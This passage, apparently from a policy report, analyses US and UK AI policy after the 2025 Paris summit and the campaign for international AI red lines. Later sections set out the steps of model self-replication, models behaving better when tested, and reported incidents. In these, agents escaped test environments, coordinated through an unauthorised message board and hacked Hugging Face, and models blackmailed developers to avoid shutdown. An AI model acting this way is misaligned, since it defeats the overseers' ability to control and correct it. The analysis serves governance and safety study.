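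He then set out the four points. First, he said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States would be the preferred partner of countries that wanted to use it. Second, he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Third, he said AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship. Fourth, he said AI should make workers more productive and better paid instead of replacing them.

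Arguing against regulation, Vance compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said a new industrial revolution would never happen if rules deterred innovators from taking risks. He also said the most aggressive demands for rules very often come from companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a safety regulation helps the public or those companies.

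That suspicion is partly reasonable, since a start-up can afford fewer lawyers than Google. But it applies much more to broad rules on everyone who uses AI than to the kind of limit ministers had discussed in Seoul. A threshold for severe risks would apply to the few companies able to train the most capable models, most of which are incumbents. In *Expert Comment*, three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, add that a government worried about market power would enforce competition law vigorously, which they doubted the Trump administration would do. They also point out that the Paris statement lists avoiding market concentration among its priorities, and that its aims for workers resemble Vance's. He could therefore have accepted the text on both subjects.

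Vance was angrier about Europe. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that its data-protection law, the GDPR, imposed endless legal costs on smaller firms, some of which had blocked European users. He had heard that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". Both laws deal with online content or personal data and don't stop a company from developing a dangerous frontier model, so his dislike of them is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a rule that did. He also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster the technology rather than strangle it, so he did not reject international rules altogether.

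In his speech, Vance also called for restrictions on other countries. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, work with allies to extend those protections, and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities" that threaten Americans. He warned that governments buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, from CCTV cameras to 5G equipment, would be "chaining" their nations to a master that wanted to seize their information infrastructure. He did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, thought he appeared to mean it. According to Worldcrunch, Vance had left the official dinner the previous evening just before the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, rose to speak.

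An export control on chips is a limit on AI, because it restricts who can develop powerful systems. Vance therefore favoured limits on America's rivals while opposing them for American developers. This is a serious obstacle to an international agreement on frontier AI, which would have to restrain both American and Chinese companies to be of much use.

### What Washington disliked in the text

Journalists and analysts supplied some of the reasons that Vance did not give. CSIS wrote that the United States had reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, cites a more specific report from *The Times* in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the London defence think tank RUSI. According to *The Times*, the United States had stipulated that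 the statement should not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

The version of the statement that the Prime Minister of Canada published makes it possible to compare these objections with the final wording.

| Reported American objection | What the final statement contains |
|---|---|
| Multilateralism and the UN | General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, and a planned UN dialogue and scientific panel |
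| Inclusivity and diversity | "Inclusive" four times in the body and once in the title; gender equality; linguistic diversity |
| Environmental impact | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet"; an observatory of AI's energy use |
| Existential risk | Nothing |

If the reports are right, the French hosts kept almost everything the Americans objected to but dropped the one item that concerned catastrophic harm. This does not show that Washington had it removed. EU governments had approved a text that did not mention severe risks on 6 February, and the French had their own reasons for leaving them out, so the Americans may have been asking for a change that had already been made. The only evidence linking the refusal to frontier risk is the report in *The Times*, which suggests that the United States would also have rejected a stronger statement. That report is second-hand, and the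 administration did not confirm it.

The other objections are easier to believe because they match what the Trump administration was doing elsewhere. Worldcrunch noted that the statement was the first international document drafted since Trump's return, and that by then he had abandoned the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. It argued that the dispute was more about the worldview behind the statement than its wording. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a British non-profit, told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that it was unsurprising for this administration to refuse a commitment to inclusive, equitable and sustainable AI. The administration would probably have refused a statement on any other subject that used the same language and deferred to the UN in the same way.

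### What ministers told Parliament

The British government gave its reasons on the day and repeated them for months. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government "agreed with much" of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Downing Street spokesman gave a slightly different reason, saying that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". The word "security" suggests that the government found the statement too weak. "Opportunity" was Vance's word, and nobody explained what it meant in the British objection.

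Members of Parliament asked for details the next day. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Commons that national security was an issue "that we wanted to raise at the summit" and that it had prevented Britain from signing. According to the record of the debate, Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), he also listed four things that Britain did sign or join in Paris: a coalition for sustainable AI, a network of observatories on AI and work, a statement with France on cyber-security, and a statement on AI and gender.

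A peer then asked in writing whether the government meant to suggest amendments to the declaration. On 26 February the science minister, Lord Vallance, answered with the same two objections and proposed no amendment (Vallance, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In the House of Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details". When another peer asked whether Britain was going backwards since Bletchley and Seoul, he replied that it was "most certainly not" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 7 July the Earl of Effingham asked again why Britain had refused. Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, gave no reason and offered to write (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Her letter of 24 July repeated the February objections almost word for word (Twycross, 2025).

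In more than five months of public answers, no minister identified a sentence that Britain could not accept or one that it had wanted to add. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had said at the outset that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Kramer's question about what would have to be removed may have missed the problem, however, because Britain may have objected to what the statement left out. Kyle's remark about an issue that Britain had wanted to raise fits that explanation.

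British officials had good reason to find the Paris statement weak on security. It omitted the severe risks that ministers had listed in Seoul, where Britain was co-host. Britain had also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and its safety institute housed the secretariat, as DSIT, the science and technology department, told a parliamentary committee. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the summit's organisers relegated discussion of that report to a back room.

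Britain's complaint about global governance is less convincing. The Paris statement is vague on the subject. Its signatories "underline the need for a global reflection" and take note of discussions in other forums. But the Bletchley Declaration, which British officials steered to agreement in 2023, was also vague, promising action "as appropriate". A different party was in power then, but the Labour government that refused to sign in Paris still cited Bletchley with pride.

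### Whether London was following Washington

Many observers did not believe the official reasons. MLex reported speculation that Britain mostly wanted to side with the United States to keep it engaged. Tennison could not tell whether the government objected to anything in particular or was "trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Tasioulas and colleagues saw the refusal as strategic alignment with Washington, combined with an existing British preference for a less precautionary approach than the EU's.

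The circumstances support the view that Britain refused to sign in order to keep American goodwill. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, which would affect Britain, and the BBC understood that London would not immediately retaliate. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners. Britain also risked snubbing Macron at a time when it wanted closer ties with the EU, and Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that it was undercutting its credibility on safe AI. A government does not usually accept such drawbacks to avoid signing a harmless statement unless it has a good reason, and keeping American goodwill would be one.

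The British government denied that it had followed the United States. Downing Street said "This isn't about the US", and its spokesman told reporters he "wasn't aware" of the American reasons for not signing. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* reports that Alex Norris, the communities minister, answered "No" when an interviewer asked whether Britain had sided with the new administration. These denials are weak evidence, since a government that had followed Washington would have issued the same ones.

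Kyle's list of other agreements is better evidence. The Americans reportedly could not accept the themes of sustainability and gender, among others. Britain signed separate texts on both in the same week, so it clearly did not share Washington's objections. It could still have declined to sign the main statement, which made headlines, so that Washington would not stand alone, while signing lesser texts that the White House was unlikely to notice.

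Two other RUSI contributors, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, interpreted the British refusal more favourably in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They suggested that, together with continued spending on the British institute, it could be a sign that the government was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. They also imagined Britain and the EU forming a bloc on AI risk management. Kyle's statements at the time gave this view some support. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes him as warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

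The evidence best fits the view that the British government thought the statement poor and also saw no advantage in siding with France against the United States over it. If Britain had refused only to please Washington, it would be odd that it signed texts on gender and sustainability. Ministers would probably have published the stronger wording they wanted if the statement's weakness had been their only objection. Britain signed the Paris Call in November 2026 although the United States did not, which shows that it was at least not bound to follow Washington. But that was 21 months later and does not settle Britain's motive in 2025.

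### No limit to reject

The two refusals do not show that the United States and the United Kingdom rejected limits on AI, although many people inferred this, because a government could have signed the Paris statement and carried on exactly as before. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, complained that the text did not build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable.

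Vance's speech is evidence that the United States is moving away from limits, and it would have been even if he had signed. Britain, by contrast, said it wanted more about national security in the text. If that was its real reason for not signing, it wanted a stronger text.

*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that neither country signed a separate summit statement that called for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems and for human oversight in warfare. This may be more revealing, because that statement did propose a limit. But the limit concerned weapons, and a country can want to avoid committing to limits on drones while supporting strict rules for frontier models.

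### Britain after the summit: more testing and no bill

Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa (2025) regards this as a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities. Rachovitsa defines security as protecting AI systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious actors, whereas safety covers the full range of intended and unintended harm. In its public materials, the institute also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes and public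 accountability.

Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, has a strong case on discrimination and accountability, but the institute's new name is a poor guide to its work on severe risks. Its May 2025 research agenda still covered systems that might act autonomously and escape human control, a risk that doesn't require an outside threat or a malicious actor. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Its staff also continued to test new models from leading companies. This agenda was closer to the Bletchley Declaration than anything in the Paris statement was, and Britain signalled its continued commitment by funding the institute.

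But the institute could only advise. Companies gave it access voluntarily, and it had no power to delay or stop a release. Giving it that power would have required a law, and Britain's record on legislation is much worse. In January 2025, a Treasury minister wrote in UK Parliament's *FST letter on AI governance* that the government was committed to making the institute a statutory body. In April, Vallance told the Lords that the government would open a consultation on AI legislation later that year. He said the bill would leave existing uses of AI to existing regulators and deal with artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI". In a short letter in July, Twycross, a culture minister, wrote of an "ambition" to bring forward legislation and did not mention a consultation. That one word may mean little, but the year ended with no consultation, no bill and no statutory footing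 for the institute.

Twycross's letter may help explain the delay. She wrote that any legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security", and the government wanted to minimise the burden on business. Waiting for a global approach could delay a British law for a long time, because none existed and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had just said publicly that it disliked precautionary rules.

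Ritchie and colleagues show that British governments had preferred light regulation for years before Trump returned, so Washington was not the only influence on Britain. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones, and said Britain should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Labour's promise to regulate frontier models departed from that tradition, so keeping it required much more political effort than letting it lapse. A government's complaint that a declaration is too weak on security is much less convincing if it then does not introduce the security law it has promised.

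### The United States after the summit: deregulation and national security

American policy had changed before the Paris summit. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. This was only a duty to disclose, but it was the closest thing to a binding federal rule on frontier developers. Dropping it was a clearer move away from limits on AI than refusing to sign the Paris statement, which contained no rules.

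In June the Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security for too long. The centre was to work with companies through voluntary agreements, study "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Rachovitsa reports that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Rachovitsa also objects to the word "demonstrable", because risks that nobody is allowed to research will always look speculative. This is a real problem for loss of control, because developers have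 to study it before it happens in order to prevent it.

The plan that Vance had promised in Paris appeared on 23 July as *America's AI Action Plan*. It was consistent with his speech and with the reported objections to the summit text. The plan called for removing regulatory obstacles, steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, and deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It also criticised international bodies for promoting vague codes of conduct and burdensome regulation.

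The same document said that the most powerful models might create new national security risks, including in cyber-attacks and the development of biological and nuclear weapons. It made CAISI responsible for evaluating those risks with the companies. It also proposed research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, tighter enforcement of chip export controls, and a requirement that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The last two are legally enforceable limits and more concrete than anything that 58 states endorsed in Paris, but neither would stop an American company from training or releasing a model.

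The two renamed bodies continued to work together, as Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected after the summit. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the agent's session. The British institute had tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that the two teams reported. Evaluators working in the name of security were therefore addressing some of the dangers that governments had listed at Bletchley and Seoul. Their work led to changes in products, but only with OpenAI's consent.

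States also shape American AI policy. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This turned part of the voluntary promise from Seoul into a legal duty in the state where many of the leading companies are based. Trump responded in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

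The United States and Britain diverged in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had created in 2024 to run joint tests. Rachovitsa writes that both governments suggested renaming it and that the proposal failed. The director of South Korea's institute said of the tensions that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The United States did not take part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped lead both.

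## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and what became of it

By September 2025, governments had let their Seoul plan for shared risk thresholds lapse, and only companies had promised to stop developing a dangerous model. That month, in an open letter called the Global Call for AI Red Lines, campaigners urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, or outright prohibitions, by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

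Three organisations led the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the letter on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting, according to the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). Three days later the organisers presented it at an AI Safety Connect meeting in New York. Policymakers and scientists also held a panel on red lines there, Communications of the ACM reported.

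The signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and human rights violations. They expect human control over advanced systems to become harder to maintain within a few years. They want governments to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that every developer of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds.

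The campaign justified its short deadline partly with forecasts. In a 2024 safety evaluation by Google DeepMind, experts predicted that AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. If those experts were right, an agreement that took ten years to negotiate would come too late.

### Who signed

The organisers counted more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as supporters at the launch, and more than 300 individuals and over 90 organisations by mid-2026. Most of the support was therefore in place at the launch, which is normal for an open letter whose organisers recruit prominent names in advance.

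The signatories include former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, also signed. So did several senior people at the companies that red lines would restrict: OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton. Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

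The company employees signed as individuals, so they did not commit their employers to anything. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, did sign as an organisation. But it had also signed the Seoul commitments, and METR later listed it among the companies that had not published the safety policy they promised there.

No government signed the call. A few signatories held public office, such as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the EU's AI Act through it, but they too signed in their own names. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the signatories are norm entrepreneurs trying to persuade states. Only governments' replies can show what states will accept, however distinguished the signatories are. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* similarly warned at the launch that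 the signatories would find it hard to turn words into action.

### Banning a use or banning a behaviour

The campaign divides its examples into red lines on uses, which restrict what people may do with AI, and red lines on behaviours, which restrict what an AI system may do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy website, illustrates the difference with impersonation. A ban on the use would forbid people from using AI to imitate somebody, while a ban on the behaviour would require developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even when a user tells them to.

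Bans on uses and behaviours are also enforced at different times. A government can enforce a ban on a use by punishing people after they break it. A ban on a behaviour is meant to prevent the harm, so the developer must show before release that the system will comply. According to the explainer, this is because fines, and even criminal penalties, cannot deter behaviour that leads to irreversible loss of human control.

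For many of its examples, the campaign cites an earlier text as a precedent.

| Proposed prohibition | Type | Precedent that the campaign cites |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Use | An understanding between the US and China |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | A UNESCO recommendation that 193 states adopted |
| Helping people to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | The biological and chemical weapons conventions |
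| Self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation | Behaviour | A statement by leading scientists, including Chinese and American ones |
| Systems that humans cannot shut down after losing control | Behaviour | Guidelines that experts and civil society groups endorsed in 2018 |

States produced the precedents for the two uses in the table, although the UNESCO text is not binding. The precedents for the two behaviours that involve loss of control come from scientists and campaigners. The campaign is right that it built on earlier work, but it had the least to build on for loss of control, the risk that makes its deadline urgent.

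It also stretches the term "red line" by citing OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with critical cyber-attack capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This is a threshold, because OpenAI may resume development once it has done so. Companies find thresholds much easier to accept than prohibitions, so adopting one is weak evidence that they would accept a red line.

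### What a ban on self-replication would have to settle

According to the explainer, self-replication is one of the easier behaviours to define because it involves identifiable actions. It is hard to say exactly when a system is "seeking power". Self-replication is therefore a good test of whether red lines can work at all. The campaign's red line on self-replication would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization".

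Negotiators would first need a definition. The explainer recommends identifying behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. For example, if an engineer tells a model to copy its own weights to a backup server, this is acceptable because a person ordered it. If a model copies its weights to a rented computer outside the company and starts running there without being asked, it has clearly crossed the line.

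Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to keep a website online no matter what, and the agent starts ten more copies of itself. The customer approved the goal but never mentioned copies, and the weights may never have left the developer's servers. The agreement would have to specify whether running another copy counts as replication and whether a broad instruction counts as explicit authorisation. These questions matter commercially because companies sell agents that work in teams.

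The word "capable" raises another problem. A ban on the capability would apply to a model that could copy itself but never does. Inspectors could test for the capability fairly directly, but the ban might soon cover every model that is good at administering computers. A ban on the act alone would allow those models, but inspectors would then have to predict what a model will do when nobody is watching.

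The next task is to measure the behaviour. Evaluators could divide replication into steps, such as obtaining the weights, moving them out of the company's network, paying for computing power, and installing and running the copy, and test each step in a sealed environment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model succeeds at each of these four steps half the time. It would then complete the whole chain in about 6 per cent of attempts, but the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − (15/16)^100, or about 99.8 per cent. A usable threshold would therefore have to specify how many attempts the model gets, as well as which tools and how much time.

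Proving that a model will not replicate itself is harder still. If evaluators run n tests and see no violation, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that a model breaks the rule less than once in a million tasks, they would need about three million clean tests. Even then, the results would be informative only if the tests resembled real use. People who want a model to misbehave search for the rare prompt that works, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The explainer says that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line.

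Finally, somebody other than the developer would have to verify compliance. An inspector would need to know that the developer ran the tests honestly, that the tested model is the one in use, and that the developer is not running an untested model internally. Experts at a meeting in December 2025 suggested that developers publish tamper-proof records of their models' capabilities before release, and that computing providers log large workloads. Inspectors could use these records to detect an undeclared model or a later change to a declared one, but they would have to run a model to learn how it behaves. Companies closely guard the access this requires, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would readily give it to the other's inspectors.

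A precise rule may also miss harmful behaviour very similar to what it prohibits. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. In that account, the agents evaded control but did not copy themselves, so even a perfectly enforced ban on self-replication might not have applied.

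### Objections and replies

The campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Its organisers say that scientists and diplomats must work out the definitions together, and that specialists in each field should draft the proposals. As an example, they cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which in March 2026 began to list ways AI could help people misuse chemicals. This approach is sensible, since a letter with 300 signatories is poorly suited to defining a pathogen or a cyber-weapon.

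But the letter's vagueness has the same drawback as a summit declaration's. PauseAI, which wants to stop companies developing the most powerful models, signed it, and so did senior staff at companies that build them. They could all support red lines because nobody had to say which ones. The campaign calls red lines "the lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, but the letter was no test of this, because governments would start to disagree only when they saw a draft agreement.

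The campaign proposes enforcement at three levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. This leaves open how anyone could prove that a model complies. According to the explainer, society should set the required level of safety based on its own needs, as it does for nuclear power, whether or not developers yet know how to reach it.

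The reply is consistent, but it makes the proposal much more demanding than it looks. If developers cannot show that current models stay within a strict behavioural red line, enforcing one would keep those models off the market until somebody invented a better way to show compliance. Some signatories would welcome that, but few governments would. Governments would probably accept weaker proof instead, which would turn the prohibition back into a threshold.

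The most immediate obstacle was the United States, whose representatives rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at the UN in the week of the launch. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA and one of the campaign's lead organisers, replied that this did not mean rejecting every international norm. He noted that President Trump had told the same General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. But Trump was proposing to use AI to check for biological weapons, which does not require any limit on AI. A year later, Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

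The campaign's website overstates American support. It lists Vice-President Vance among the political leaders who have spoken up for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his Paris speech. It also cites Anthropic's refusal, in early 2026, to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The refusal was a costly signal from Anthropic, but as evidence about the American government it counts against the campaign, because the government wanted the restrictions removed.

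The campaign also responds that determined coalitions can act without the great powers, citing the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty, so it has not restricted any of the arsenals it was written to abolish. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China could fail in the same way.

### The Athens Roundtable

The letter demanded a working agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' own plan would only have started negotiations by then. They hoped that some countries would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, and that the UN's Global Dialogue would define a clear and verifiable set in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations on a treaty or a group of willing states would launch them.

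Experts had doubts about the treaty route within weeks. The Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law that The Future Society organises, met in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 people from 16 countries discussed which AI risks are unacceptable and how to prohibit them. They included staff from governments, national AI safety institutes, the OECD, UNESCO and frontier AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups their answers into seven domains:

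- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The participants also discussed specific prohibitions, which won notable support but not full consensus. One would bar AI from deciding criminal sentences. Another would keep a system off the market if it could shift people's beliefs on a scale that threatened their autonomy. A third would ban systems from updating their own weights while in use, including through "online learning". Since online learning is common and often harmless, this ban would need careful exceptions.

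They acknowledged several difficulties. Companies already use AI to help train other AI systems, so any line between acceptable and unacceptable self-improvement would look arbitrary. If a rule requires a human to approve an AI system's decisions, an inspector can hardly tell whether that person considers each decision or just clicks "yes". Governments and companies might claim exemptions for national security. Any universal red line on loss of control would need cooperation between the United States and China.

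Participants broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred that governments introduce red lines gradually, through public procurement, regulation of particular industries, and model laws that countries could adapt. For weapons of mass destruction, several wanted courts to apply existing treaties to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. Participants also strongly agreed that independent testing of models before release should be mandatory. One of the letter's organisers hosted the event, only ten weeks after the letter. The participants still wanted red lines, but they evidently did not expect a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

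Within about six months of the launch, the campaign had held six workshops in five countries and spoken to diplomats from more than twenty countries. The workshops drew representatives from the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. According to the organisers, participants at every workshop independently named the same six areas of risk. These roughly match the Athens list, minus critical infrastructure and human rights. The agreement is encouraging, but the organisers chose the guests and the subject. It is also much easier for a diplomat to agree that biological weapons are an unacceptable risk than to accept inspections of their country's AI companies.

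### How far existing rules match

An international agreement could build on domestic laws if governments already prohibited similar things. In August 2026, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues tested this possibility in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define an AI middle power as a place that has influence over how companies deploy AI but no frontier developer of its own. They studied the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK.

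The researchers worked from the original texts of laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills that existed by 30 July 2026, and kept the 101 that define general-purpose AI or address risks specific to it. They recorded individual provisions in four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. When a thorough search found nothing, they recorded that too, so that readers could tell the absence of a rule from a gap in the research. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The study excludes defence and national security, and therefore autonomous weapons, because many of those rules are secret.

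The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 54 per cent fall within the Athens domains, excluding the military one, and 43 per cent fall within the six areas from the Global Call's workshops. The first share is higher mainly because the Athens list includes human rights and justice, a domain that covers several EU bans, such as those on scraping facial images and on certain kinds of real-time biometric identification.

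These percentages measure how many existing bans concern a proposed domain, not how well the bans cover it. Most of the matching bans concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights. The researchers found only one prohibition on helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and none on offensive cyber capabilities or autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They found more on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates.

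Even where several governments address the same danger, their rules have little in common. Rules on loss of control from four jurisdictions, for example, all have different thresholds and triggers. Emirati ethics texts state that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales has guidance on limiting self-replication and being able to switch a system off. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice describes when a developer should not proceed.

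Most of the bans also apply at a later stage than the campaign wants. Ninety of the 127 prohibit a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. No ban in the sample specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

The prohibitions also have weak provisions for enforcement, and 56 per cent do not identify who would detect a violation. Those that mention detection usually leave it to the organisation being restricted or do not name anyone. By the study's percentages, only about eight of the 127 bans identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans most often lack a means of detection, with none given in 27 of 39. They tend to appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary policing, whereas conditional bans often cover companies that regulators already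 supervise.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that an international agreement on red lines could draw little from existing national rules. One of the paper's five authors works at The Future Society, but the result is inconvenient for the campaign, so bias in its favour seems unlikely. A more important limitation is that the sample leaves out the United States and China. The study also covers only what the texts require, not what officials or companies do in practice.

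The campaign is therefore right that governments already have AI red lines, at least for surveillance and images of child abuse, where older laws provided a model. For dangerous capabilities, negotiators would have to write most of the rules from scratch. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of the gaps at home before they reach an international agreement. This resembles the gradual approach the experts preferred in London.

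### September 2026: Türk's speech and a narrower demand

Almost a year after its launch, the campaign gained a prominent ally in Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In *HRC63*, his opening statement to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Türk (2026) said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He asked the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree, "at a minimum", on red lines, and called for independent verification.

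Türk suggested that a line might be drawn at AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, which he called "AI that is too powerful". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both examples resemble documented events: the Hugging Face incident in July, and behaviour that several laboratories had reported in their own tests. Türk promised to write to AI companies and ask them to reduce the risks within their control.

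This was more specific than anything in the Paris statement, and it came from a senior UN official rather than a campaigner. But the High Commissioner cannot make rules for states or commit them to anything, so his speech is no better evidence of what governments want than the letter was. He seemed aware of this, asking "But where is the action?" after saying that everyone acknowledges the need for AI governance.

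On 24 September, two of the campaign's three lead organisers narrowed their demand. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, 2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, until it can be done safely. The organisers worry that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that this process would widen the gap. Segerie had earlier argued for a red line at self-improvement because such a line would stop the precursors of more dangerous systems.

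The subject was well chosen, because people inside the companies were voicing similar fears. Pachocki, a signatory of the Global Call, had warned that AI systems were close to improving themselves recursively, according to *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that Anthropic had written that slowing development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) had already proposed that no government permit fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it.

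Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on AI self-improvement. The September statement proposes that governments use those limits as a starting point for a common threshold that outsiders can verify. The organisers also want an independent authority with the power to enforce safety requirements, including for models that companies use only internally. They want auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results, and rules for reporting serious incidents and shutting systems down.

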